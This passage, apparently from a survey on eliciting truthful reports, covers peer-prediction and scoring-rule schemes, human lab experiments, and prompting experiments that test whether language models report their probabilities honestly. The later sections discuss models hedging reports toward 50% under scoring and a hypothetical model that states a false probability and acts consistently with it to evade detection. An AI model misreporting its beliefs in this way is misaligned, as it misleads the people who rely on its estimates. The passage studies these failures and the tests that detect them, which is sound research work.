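With more than two possible reports, rewarding only exact matches can fail. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, another grader becomes more likely to give it a 1 or a 2. Graders can then earn more by agreeing to say 1 whenever they think 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues tested how common this problem is on 325,523 marks that students on online courses gave each other's work. Exact matching avoided the problem for only about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none with more. Correlated agreement therefore also counts two different reports as agreement when one makes the other more likely.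 The designer must know which pairs of reports these are, but not the probabilities. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) adds that honesty is strictly the best reply to honesty only if no two reports have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. If "ape" and "monkey" are positively correlated with exactly the same labels, for example, the scheme can't motivate anyone to distinguish them.

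*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removes the need to know these correlations by using the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For yes/no reports, this is the product of the two probabilities of agreement minus the product of the two probabilities of disagreement. Honest diners both say "high" with probability 0.34, both say "low" with probability 0.34, and disagree in each direction with probability 0.16, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both always say "high", it is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0.

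The average payment is proportional to the squared determinant, which is 0.0081 for honest diners. The website can estimate the squared determinant without knowing any probabilities if Alice and Bob both review the same four restaurants. It splits the restaurants into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if both diners said "high" about one restaurant and "low" about the other. It scores −1 if Alice said "high" and Bob "low" about one restaurant, and Alice said "low" and Bob "high" about the other. Any other pattern scores 0. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores, which averages four times the squared determinant, or 0.0324.

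Misreporting can't raise this average. A diner who says "high" after a quarter of their low experiences multiplies the determinant by 0.75, which reduces the average payment by 44%. Any other distortion also multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Because this is true whatever the other diner does, the scheme is *dominantly truthful*, a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. The scheme also works for people with opposite tastes. If Bob tends to like the restaurants that Alice dislikes, the determinant becomes −0.09 but its square is unchanged, while a website that rewarded matching reports would pay them an average of −0.18 for honest reports.

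This robustness makes the payments noisier. In the restaurant example, an honest diner's total reaches two standard deviations above zero after about 60 payments under correlated agreement, but after about 300 under the determinant scheme. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that any scheme with the same guarantees needs at least four tasks for yes/no reports and at least ten for ratings from one to five. If Alice gives one to five stars and Bob only a thumbs up or down, every such scheme must pay Alice zero on average. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes a framework that can instead pay each person the mutual information between the two reports, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Honest diners would earn 0.066 and constant reports 0, but no fixed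 number of tasks is enough to estimate mutual information without bias.

### Coordination that several tasks do not prevent

These schemes assume that the tasks are similar and that people treat them all the same way. A version of correlated agreement in Feng, Yu and Chen's *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) compares Alice's verdict on each restaurant with Bob's verdicts on the same restaurant and on the previous one. If both say "high" about every odd-numbered restaurant and "low" about every even-numbered one, they always agree about the same restaurant and never about consecutive ones, so they earn 1 each time instead of 0.18. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by giving each person the tasks in a random order.

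Feng and colleagues also study reporters who learn by trial and error. They prove that, for yes/no reports, two reporters will either both become honest or both say the opposite of what they observed if they use certain learning methods. These methods depend only on accumulated rewards and must meet a condition on how firmly they settle on the option with the highest reward. Having *no regret*, meaning that over time the reporters do about as well as they would have done with the best single strategy, does not guarantee this result, because two reporters can have no regret while ignoring everything they observe.

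In the restaurant example, no scheme can prevent everyone from swapping the labels. If all diners say "low" after a high experience and "high" after a low one, their reports have the same joint probabilities as honest reports. Feng and colleagues note that knowing which answer is more common could reveal the swap, but in this example the two are equally common. Shnayder and colleagues consider swapping unlikely in practice because it takes coordination and pays no more than honesty.

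Coordinating on a shared cue that is easy to observe is a more serious problem because it can pay more than honesty. Suppose diners say "high" only if the restaurant's name begins with a letter from A to M, which they can do without eating there. If half of all restaurants have such names, diners always agree about the same restaurant and agree about different ones half the time. Correlated agreement then pays them 0.5, nearly three times as much as honesty, and the determinant rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

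Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) turn this into a general objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. A scheme that uses only reports, without the probabilities behind them, can't distinguish reports about the quality of the food from reports about something else everyone can see. They prove that for every such scheme there are situations in which a shared cue pays everyone more than honesty. Not every cue pays more. If diners used a cue on which they agreed only 60% of the time, correlated agreement would pay them 0.1, so honesty would be better unless the effort of judging the food outweighed the difference in pay. But the designer can't know which cues people share.

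Gao and colleagues suggest checking some reports against a trusted reviewer and paying a flat fee for the rest. Suppose the reviewer always knows whether a restaurant is good, and judging the food takes effort worth 0.03 to a diner. For checked restaurants, the site pays diners for agreeing with the reviewer about the same restaurant and deducts for agreement across different restaurants. Honest diners earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per check on average, and diners who base their ratings on the alphabet earn nothing. Checking 10% of the reviews is enough to cover the effort, whatever the other diners do.

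If the site replaces the flat fee with correlated agreement, diners who coordinate on the alphabet earn 0.5 for every unchecked review, so the site has to check more than 56% of reviews before honesty pays everyone better. Peer prediction makes the incentives worse than the flat fee did, and Gao and colleagues prove that the same is true of all the comparable schemes they examined. With a flat fee, the site only has to persuade each diner individually, whereas peer prediction also rewards diners for staying with the group. The comparison assumes that trusted checks are possible and that the designer doesn't care how large the payments are. It offers no alternative for questions that nobody can check.

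### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum avoids the need for known probabilities, because each person forecasts the others' answers as well as giving their own. Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who give answer k, let yₖ be one person's forecast of that share, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts, which is the exponential of their average logarithm. A person who gives answer k receives

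information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

and a person's forecast receives

prediction score = Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

The total score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where the designer chooses a positive α. The prediction score is the logarithmic rule applied to the forecast, shifted so that a perfect forecast earns 0.

Suppose the restaurant is good and thousands of diners report honestly, so 80% say "high". Those who had a high experience forecast that 68% will say "high", and the others forecast 32%. The geometric mean of the forecasts is 0.585 for "high" and 0.372 for "low". The information score is therefore ln(0.8/0.585) = 0.31 for saying "high" and ln(0.2/0.372) = −0.62 for saying "low". The prediction score is −0.04 for diners who had a high experience and −0.49 for the others.

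Diners who had a low experience score badly here because the restaurant was good, but they didn't know that when they answered. They thought it had an 80% chance of being bad, in which case the information scores for "low" and "high" would be swapped. Their expected score was therefore 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.13 for an honest "low" and −0.43 for a false "high". Honesty has the higher expected score because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who had a high experience expects 68% of diners to say "high" but expects the average forecast to be only about 56%, because some forecasters had a low experience and so predicted fewer "high" answers.

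This argument assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities and learns the same thing from the same experience. This may not hold for a diner who knows their tastes are unusual. Suppose someone who dislikes chilli has a bad meal at a Sichuan restaurant and expects only 10% of diners to say "low", while everyone else forecasts 30%. Their expected information score is ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 for an honest "low" and ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 for a false "high".

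The truth serum also doesn't rule out collusion. If everyone says "high" and forecasts that everyone will, both scores are 0. Honest diners have an average information score of 0.13 and an average prediction score of −0.13, so they earn the same on average as colluding diners if α = 1, and more if α is below 1. Kong and colleagues note that, in Prelec's scheme, no equilibrium has a higher average information score than honesty, though others may equal it.

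Prelec's proof requires an unlimited number of respondents. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a robust version for yes/no answers that works with three. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the site takes the second person's forecast, moves it up if the first person says "high" and down if they say "low", and scores the result against the third person's answer. A forecast of 0.68, for example, moves to 1 or to 0.36. If the first person had a high experience, the chance that the third did too is 0.76, which is closer to 1. If the first person had a low experience, the chance is 0.5, which is closer to 0.36. The quadratic rule favors the closer forecast, so the first person does best by reporting honestly. A separate payment rewards the accuracy of each person's own forecast.

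Comparing answers with forecasts can also help find the right answer to a factual question. The *surprisingly popular* rule, from a 2017 paper by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, chooses the answer whose actual share exceeds its forecast share by the most. Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they expect 80% of people to say so. The other 40% say it isn't, but expect 70% to say it is. The average forecast for "yes" is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%. Only 60% said "yes", so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the rule chooses it over the majority's answer. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists projects that apply the wider approach to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

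The rule depends on people who know the right answer also knowing that many others don't. If those who say "no" expected only 20% to say "yes", the average forecast for "yes" would be 56%, and the rule would choose Sydney.

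## Laboratory experiments with people

The theory so far assumes a reporter who can work out which report pays best. To test whether people report honestly, an experimenter has to know what they believe, and usually does so by supplying the belief. The experimenter shows someone a red urn and a blue urn, explains that a random draw picks the red one 80% of the time, and asks how likely it is that the draw picked red. Anyone who understands the question and trusts the experimenter believes 80%, so any other answer is a misreport. Economists call a belief supplied this way an induced belief.

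According to Healy and Kagel, such questions are so easy that participants may suspect a trick, and an odd answer may only reflect distrust. Harder questions, in which people revise a probability after seeing evidence, look less suspicious, but a wrong answer to one may be an honest mistake.

### False reports under the binarized rule

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize and so should keep even risk-averse people honest. Students in Pittsburgh played ten rounds for a prize of $8. In each round the chance of the red urn was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and all the students were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the prize. One group of about 60 also saw their chances of winning for each guess. For example, when they moved a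 slider to 80% for red, the screen showed that they would win with probability 96% if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue.

This group misreported the chance 41.5% of the time, and 85% of its members did so at least once. They misreported 24.6% of the time when the true chance was 50%, and 52.8% of the time otherwise. The average misreport was off by about 17 percentage points, and when the true chance wasn't 50%, more than half of the misreports lay between the true chance and 50%. Risk aversion, which the experimenters measured separately, did not predict who misreported. Some students explained that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. That is correct, but someone who believes the chance is 80% and reports 80% can expect to win 84% of the time.

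Danz and colleagues then gave another group of students the same advice and a chance at the same prize, but withheld the numbers showing how a report translated into a chance of winning. When the true chance wasn't 50%, these students misreported only 20.3% of the time, and 5.8% of their reports moved toward 50%, compared with 28.3% in the group that saw the numbers. A further group saw the numbers and had a calculator that combined them into one overall chance of winning. It misreported 39.8% of the time, with no particular drift toward 50%. From these differences, Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the original misreports came from the task itself, such as confusion about the question, 25% from a failure to combine the odds, and 37% from some other feature of the payments.

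They also dropped the forecasting question. Participants chose among the pairs of winning chances, knowing how likely each half of the pair was to apply. Most still failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and their choices again leaned toward the middle. This suggests that people find the middle payments attractive in themselves.

Such a distortion can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men chose to compete more often than women, partly because the men were more overconfident. They found the gap in confidence again only when participants didn't see the details of the binarized rule.

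### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data in their *Replication Report* and confirmed the drift toward 50%. This reanalysis checks the original analysis, but not whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with 140 planned participants, recruited at a conference, but only eight took part, too few to test the effect.

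Healy and Kagel found far less misreporting. They assigned 122 people to the binarized rule, 122 to the list of choices between a bet and a lottery, and 63 to a version without payment details. When the correct answer was 60%, 96.6% of people answering alone under the binarized rule gave it, and so did 92.1% of those without the details. Healy and Kagel suspect that their results differ from those in Pittsburgh because of the screens. Their participants typed a number, while those in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider as payment figures changed beside it.

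The slider can't be the whole explanation. The Pittsburgh students who did not see the payment figures used the same slider and did much better. Those who saw the figures still misreported 40.6% of the time, excluding the 50% rounds, even when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points. The changing figures are a more plausible cause, since they draw attention to what each report would earn. The results of Healy and Kagel's online replication, with about 100 people in each of five versions, also depended on the interface. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular payment schemes discourage honest reports. Healy and Kagel's evidence suggests that this depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the schemes.

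Healy and Kagel also had participants answer in pairs, and the researchers read the pairs' chat messages. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 pairs submitted a different belief from the one they had stated in the chat, compared with 3 of 61 pairs using the list and none of the 31 pairs without payment details. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Queensland, Healy attributes the remaining errors mainly to mistakes and adds that people often don't form a precise belief.

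The same experiment included a rule that rewards lying. It was the farmer's first payment, with a chance of winning the prize instead of money, so someone who believed 60% did best to report 100%. Yet 89.8% of the individuals reported 60%, and only 4 of 30 pairs reported something different from a belief they had stated. Many people simply answer the question, so an honest report under a proper rule is weak evidence that the rule caused the honesty. To show what the payment added, an experiment needs an improper rule or an unpaid group for comparison.

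### Larger payments, stakes and side bets

When the quadratic rule pays in money, risk-averse people should shift their reported probabilities toward 50%. Armantier and Treich tested this with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. For each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, participants chose from 149 pairs of payments. Each pair gave one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The quadratic rule generated the pairs, so each choice implied a probability. The highest payment was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9.

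On average, the choices implied probabilities that were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, with little error near 50%. Risk aversion explains only part of this pattern. The distortion grew when participants had to work out the chance of a sum of two dice instead of a number between 1 and 100, or when a coin toss decided which of two events counted, even though the true probabilities were the same. Armantier and Treich show that a dislike of unclear odds could explain this increase.

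Other groups faced the complications that the theory warns about:

- When every payment was ten times larger, so that the highest exceeded a month's starting salary for a graduate, the distortion increased. Raising the stakes to make people take the task seriously can therefore make their reports worse.
- When participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, they reported lower probabilities, like the forecaster who sells umbrellas.
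- When they could bet up to 2,000 francs on the event, those who bet more also distorted their reports more, as they would if they were using the report to insure the bet.

The effects generally went in the direction the theory predicted, though their sizes did not always match. In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, Mariana Blanco and colleagues (2010) examined games in which players chose a move and also earned money for predicting someone else's. They compared payments that allowed hedging with payments that ruled it out, and concluded that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When the opportunity was obvious and well paid, many players hedged, and some changed their own move because they expected others to hedge.

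### Paying compared with simply asking

If payment schemes distort reports, simply asking people for their beliefs might work better. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with unpaid introspection and with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which resembles the list of choices except that the participant enters one number. In that method, a chance of winning is drawn at random. Someone who reports 70% gets a lottery ticket with the drawn chance if it is above 70%, and otherwise wins if the event happens.

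Both incentive schemes took participants more time and effort than introspection. The binarized rule also produced systematically larger errors than introspection, and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method produced somewhat larger ones. Participants who were good at reasoning about probabilities made fewer errors under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, but not under the binarized rule. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy between the same two schemes and a flat fee when participants reported induced probabilities.

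The unpaid groups in these studies had little reason to lie, and participants could calculate the answers. The results are therefore a poor guide to situations where honesty is embarrassing or takes work, which is where incentives can help most.

### Peer prediction with candy

Peer prediction has uninformative equilibria, but Miller and colleagues expected people to tend to report honestly anyway, because strangers have trouble coordinating and many people dislike lying. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

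In the game, the players were children who each secretly received one candy at a Halloween house. Half the houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and gummy bears otherwise. A clown asked each child which candy they got and paid them according to everyone's claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims, but could not talk.

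In one version, two players who both claimed M&M's earned $1.50 each, and two who both claimed gummy bears earned $1.20 each. When their claims differed, the player who claimed M&M's earned $0.10 and the other earned $0.30. As in the restaurant example, honesty is an equilibrium, but both players earn more if they always claim M&M's. Three other versions changed the payments to make coordination harder or less attractive.

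| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on one shared claim | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match another player; M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (M&M's) | 5% |
| Match another player; both candies pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Four players; anyone gains by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | not an equilibrium | none |
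| Four players; unanimous claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Players settled on gummy bears in the second version because slightly more of them had received that candy, and several said in the exit survey that they had done so deliberately. In the third version, more than half of the players used a strategy close to choosing at random. In the fourth, players did not reach any equilibrium, but they earned $0.57 on average, more than honesty would have paid. Players did not become honest even though Gao and colleagues had removed the reward for collusion.

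Gao and colleagues identified these strategies by fitting a statistical model in which each player follows one of four hidden strategies and occasionally switches. A simpler method, looking for players whose claims matched one strategy until the end of the game, gave nearly the same results.

In a comparison group, each player received $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with only about 15% in the version where M&M's paid more. Unlike the players in that version, those in the comparison group played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Peer prediction might also have looked better if honest reporting had taken effort. The players saw their candy on the screen, while a restaurant reviewer has to eat the meal and form an opinion. The scheme's main purpose is to pay for that effort, which the game didn't require.

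### The truth serum and tests outside the laboratory

The best-known test of the Bayesian truth serum is an anonymous survey of psychologists about questionable research practices, by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012). Gao and colleagues recount that respondents with truth-serum incentives admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. Because such admissions are embarrassing, the difference probably reflects greater honesty, but nobody could check the answers.

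In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec showed people lists of items such as brand names and scientific terms and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so any claim to recognize one of those was false. Participants paid by the truth serum claimed to recognize fewer invented items, even when they also earned extra for every item they claimed to know. That extra payment gave them a reason to lie, which players in the candy game lacked because they received a flat fee.

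There is less evidence from everyday use. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran an online polling platform and found that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event. The study compared two paid schemes, so it can't show whether either one works better than an ordinary poll. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes applied several schemes to three million marks that online students had given one another. The students had never been offered those payments, so the simulation measures how strong the incentives would have been, not how students would have responded.

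### Reporters who receive no money and answer once

In the closest human counterpart to telling a model about a payment, Armantier and Treich asked a group in Ouagadougou to make choices as if the highest payment were 40,000 francs. The participants knew that everyone would receive a flat 3,000. Their reports were less biased but noisier than those of people who could really win the money. A described payment may therefore not reproduce the distortions of a real one. The comparison is loose because these participants knew the payment was imaginary, whereas a prompt may promise a model money as if it were real.

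Aversion to risking one's own money can't directly explain conservative reports from a model that receives none. A safe-looking 75% can still attract a model, since the model only has to read the payment figures. A model might also imitate the cautious answers that people write. The urn design can be used with models without any assumption about money. An experimenter can tell a model the probability, then compare its reports across prompts that contain only the question, add that honesty pays best, or include the full formula.

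Most of these experiments gave people several rounds to learn. Danz and colleagues ran one group that began without payment figures but saw after each round what its reports had earned. In the first two rounds, its members misreported 21.7% of the time, about as often as the group that never saw the figures. In the last two, they misreported 34.2% of the time. Danz and colleagues count this as further evidence of a drift toward the center. But when the true chance was not 50%, the share of reports that erred toward the nearest extreme rose from 15.4% to 27.5%, while the share that moved toward 50% rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. Learning from results therefore distorted reports differently from seeing the whole payment table.

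A model that answers once, in a fresh conversation, gets no such feedback, so people's first rounds are the fairer comparison. Players in the candy game also took time to coordinate. When M&M's paid more, everyone always claimed M&M's at the start of 8% of the games and at the end of 46%. But a model's training data may include many explanations of scoring rules and coordination games, so its first answer may not resemble a novice's.

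## Prompting experiments: a stated scoring rule and the probabilities reported

The simplest way to use a scoring rule with a language model is to describe it in the prompt. An experimenter needs several comparisons to find out whether the description changes the probability the model reports.

Suppose the experimenter tells a model that a random draw picks the red urn 80% of the time and asks how likely red is. One prompt mentions no rule, another the quadratic rule and a third the logarithmic rule. A fourth describes the farmer's first payment, which pays the probability given to the actual outcome and therefore rewards a report of 100%. A model that maximises its expected score reports 80% under the two proper rules and 100% under the improper one. A model that simply answers the question reports 80% all four times, so only the improper rule distinguishes these two models. A model that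 hedges, or imitates people who do, moves toward 50% under the quadratic rule. It may move further if the prompt promises more money, as people in Ouagadougou did when the payments were ten times larger. The experimenter should therefore also vary the stake.

The questions need known probabilities because a shift from 80% to 70% on a real patient could be either hedging or a correction. The experimenter also has to ask each question many times, since a model's answers vary between conversations. If single answers have a standard deviation of ten points, a two-point shift reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 answers to each prompt. A control prompt that replaces the scoring rule with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show whether any extra text has a similar effect.

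### Medical questions with and without a rule

Yamin and colleagues carried out part of this design. They described patients to GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and asked how likely each patient was to have a condition. The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. Each task had 200 cases, and the models answered every case five times.

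The standard prompt asked only for the probability. A second prompt added that the estimate would be evaluated by squared error, explained the term, and asked for the model's best estimate. A third did the same for absolute error. A fourth mentioned no score but told the model to start from how common the condition is and then update on the evidence. None of the prompts promised a reward or explained which report would score best.

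The table shows the standard deviation of repeated answers to the standard prompt, and the root mean squared difference between those answers and the answers to each of the other prompts. Both are in percentage points and averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Variation in repeated answers | Squared-error prompt | Absolute-error prompt | Bayesian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
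| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the squared-error prompt changed the reports no more than repeating the question did. The Bayesian prompt changed every model's reports more, so the method could detect the effect of a prompt. Llama's reports changed a lot under both error prompts, and by almost the same amount. The two prompts differ only in the rule they describe, so the added paragraph probably caused the change, rather than the mathematics of either rule.

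The absolute-error prompt is the most informative of the four, because absolute error is the improper rule behind the farmer's first payment. A model that believed 70% would get its best expected score by reporting 100%, a move of 30 points, but GPT-5 with high reasoning moved about 6 points on average. It evidently wasn't choosing the report with the best expected score, so its steadiness under the squared-error prompt can't be attributed to that rule being proper. Both prompts also asked for the model's best estimate, and the model may just have followed that request.

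The comparison with repeated answers is rough. In one description of the measure, Yamin and colleagues compare averages over repetitions. Averages of five answers vary less than single answers, so chance alone would then produce a difference only about 63% as large as the variation in the table. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning that is 7 points, so the real shift could be about 8 points. Even this would be smaller than the distortion among the Pittsburgh students who saw payment figures, which is at least 11 points on the same measure. The measure also doesn't show the direction of a shift, so it can't distinguish hedging from exaggeration.

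### Whether the reported probability is a belief

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same patient's case and asked whether it could make a diagnosis, and which one it would make if it had to. They sorted the answers into three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

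The first test requires that a model's action add no information about the patient beyond the probability it reported. For example, a model fails if, among patients to whom it gave a 60% chance of heart disease, 80% of those it diagnosed were ill but only 40% of those it cleared were.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Yamin and colleagues measured the failure as the information that the action and the outcome share after taking the report into account. A perfect result is 0, and the results ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on colic. To judge the practical size of the failures, they predicted each action from the report alone, then from the report and the true outcome. Adding the outcome improved the predictions by 0.2% to 12% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 23% for DeepSeek R1 on fever. Recalibrating the reports to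 match observed frequencies didn't remove the failures.

A failure need not mean that the model misreported. Repeated answers varied by about ten points, so any single report is an imprecise measure of whatever governs the decision. A decision made in another conversation can therefore add information even if the model never misreports, just as a second reading of a patient's temperature adds to the first.

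The second test requires that, as the reported probability of illness rises, the model shifts toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nobody knows how a model values deferring, so Yamin and colleagues grouped the cases by reported probability and searched for any values of the three actions that would make the choices shift in the right direction from each group to the next. For 9 of the 16 combinations, they found values under which every change in the choices was strictly in the right direction. When they compared two actions at a time, GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations on any task, and nearly all the violations by other models involved deferring.

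A model that reported random numbers and chose actions at random would pass the first test, because its actions would reveal nothing about the patient, but it would fail the second.

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests doesn't prove that a report is honest. A careful deceiver could pick a false probability and then act as if it were true. A model could also pass without planning to deceive. If it halved every belief before reporting it, so that 80% always became 40%, its reports would carry the same information as its beliefs, and its decisions would still move in step with its reports. It would pass both tests even though every report above 0% was wrong. Hedging under the quadratic rule distorts reports in a similarly regular way, so these tests wouldn't reveal it. They can show that a model's reports are disconnected from its decisions, but not that the reports match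 its beliefs.

### Known probabilities and a series of decisions

Sun and colleagues used questions with known answers and a quadratic scoring rule. Each prompt contained a table of past cases with yes/no features and a yes/no outcome, and asked for the probability of a positive outcome in a new case. The true probability ranged from 2% to 98% and could be estimated from the table. The prompt included the scoring formula and a statement that reporting one's true probability exactly gives the highest expected score.

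Other prompts gave the model the costs of a false positive and a false negative, which always added up to 10, and asked it to label the same new case positive or negative. If a false positive costs 3 and a false negative 7, a positive label has the lower expected cost when the case's probability of being positive is above a threshold of 30%. The prompts used nine thresholds, from 10% to 90%.

Sun and colleagues always included a scoring rule, so their experiment can't show whether the rule changed the reports. It can show whether models drift toward 50% when they see the formula, as the Pittsburgh students did. On the easiest tables, with no features or one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning made no costly errors at any threshold, either in their decisions or in the decisions their reports implied. When the true probability was 82%, their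 average reports must therefore have been at least 80%, since a lower report would have implied the wrong decision at the 80% threshold. The same reasoning applies at 62%, 72% and 92%, so these models' average reports can't have drifted toward 50% by more than two points at any of those probabilities.

With three or five features, the correct probability is less clear because the outcome depended on how many features were present, and the models weren't told this. They could instead look for past cases with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues judged the answers against those exact matches, the models' average loss fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. An apparent misreport on these harder tables may therefore reflect only a different reading of the data.

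If a model chooses the positive label at a threshold of 30%, the negative label at 40% and the positive label again at 50%, no single probability can explain all three choices. The table below gives the share of nine-decision series in which the model switched labels at most once.

| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
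| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, thinking | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Reasoning made a large difference for GPT-5.5. The reported probability matched the switch point most closely in the three settings at the top of the table, and less closely for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. Sun and colleagues could compare the two numbers only where the series was consistent. This excludes more than half of Qwen's answers on the harder tables, which makes its match look closer than it is.

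For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, 98.4% of decisions agreed with the probability the model had reported in a separate conversation. Agreement rose to 99.8% when the report was still in view. The few disagreements between separate conversations therefore seem to come from slightly different estimates rather than trouble with the costs.

### A scored forecast that fell to 50%

Telling a model how its probabilities will be scored can change the probabilities it reports. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model plays a twelve-round game in which it judges whether another player's reports about a hidden chip are truthful. In each round, the model gives a number for how reliable the report is. In one version, nobody scores this number. In another, the game program scores it with the quadratic rule but never shows whether the report was true. In a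 third, the program scores it and reveals the chip after each round.

Luna, a smaller OpenAI model run on its low setting, stated 50% in all twelve rounds when the game scored its forecasts but kept the truth hidden. Without scoring, the figure was 81%. The forecasts from Anthropic's Opus did not change.

Luna's answer of 50% is what a hedger would choose, since it earns the same score whatever happens. If Luna really believed the 81% it reported without scoring, hedging lowered its expected score by about 0.10. But Luna had no evidence about the other player at any point. The 81% may have reflected an assumption that people tell the truth, and the prospect of a score may have led the model to admit that it didn't know. The scoring rule made Luna's report less honest if it was hedging, and more honest if it was admitting ignorance. The game can't distinguish these explanations because the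 experimenters did not give the model a probability that it ought to report.

Revealing the chip lets the model judge the other player by their record. The model then has new evidence as well as a score, so an improvement can't be attributed to the score alone.

### Bets with imaginary coins

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) let models express confidence by betting. Six models of very different ability answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted which answers would be right, in four rounds with feedback after each. In the control runs, the predictors only said whether each answer would be correct. In the betting runs, they started with a million imaginary coins, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and tried to finish with as many as possible.

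Each predictor completed three runs with betting and three without, for 5,400 predictions per condition. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). In the first round, before any feedback, the betting runs were less accurate (75.3% against 79.4%), but by the fourth they were more accurate (87.2% against 82.3%). The promise of coins alone didn't help, though it may have helped the models learn from feedback. The betting runs also received more feedback, since their summary after each round included the wins, losses and remaining balance.

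The size of the bet was more informative.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that betting reveals confidence that a yes/no prediction hides, but the stakes don't translate into probabilities, because a payoff at even odds is not a proper scoring rule for the stake. A bettor who cares only about the average outcome should put the maximum on any prediction with more than a 50% chance of being right, as far as the coins allow. In the first round, a million coins had to cover 150 predictions, so this bettor would put 100,000 on each of the ten surest and almost nothing on the rest. The payoff rewards picking out the surest predictions, but it gives little basis for deciding whether a stake of 20,000 means 80% or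 90%.

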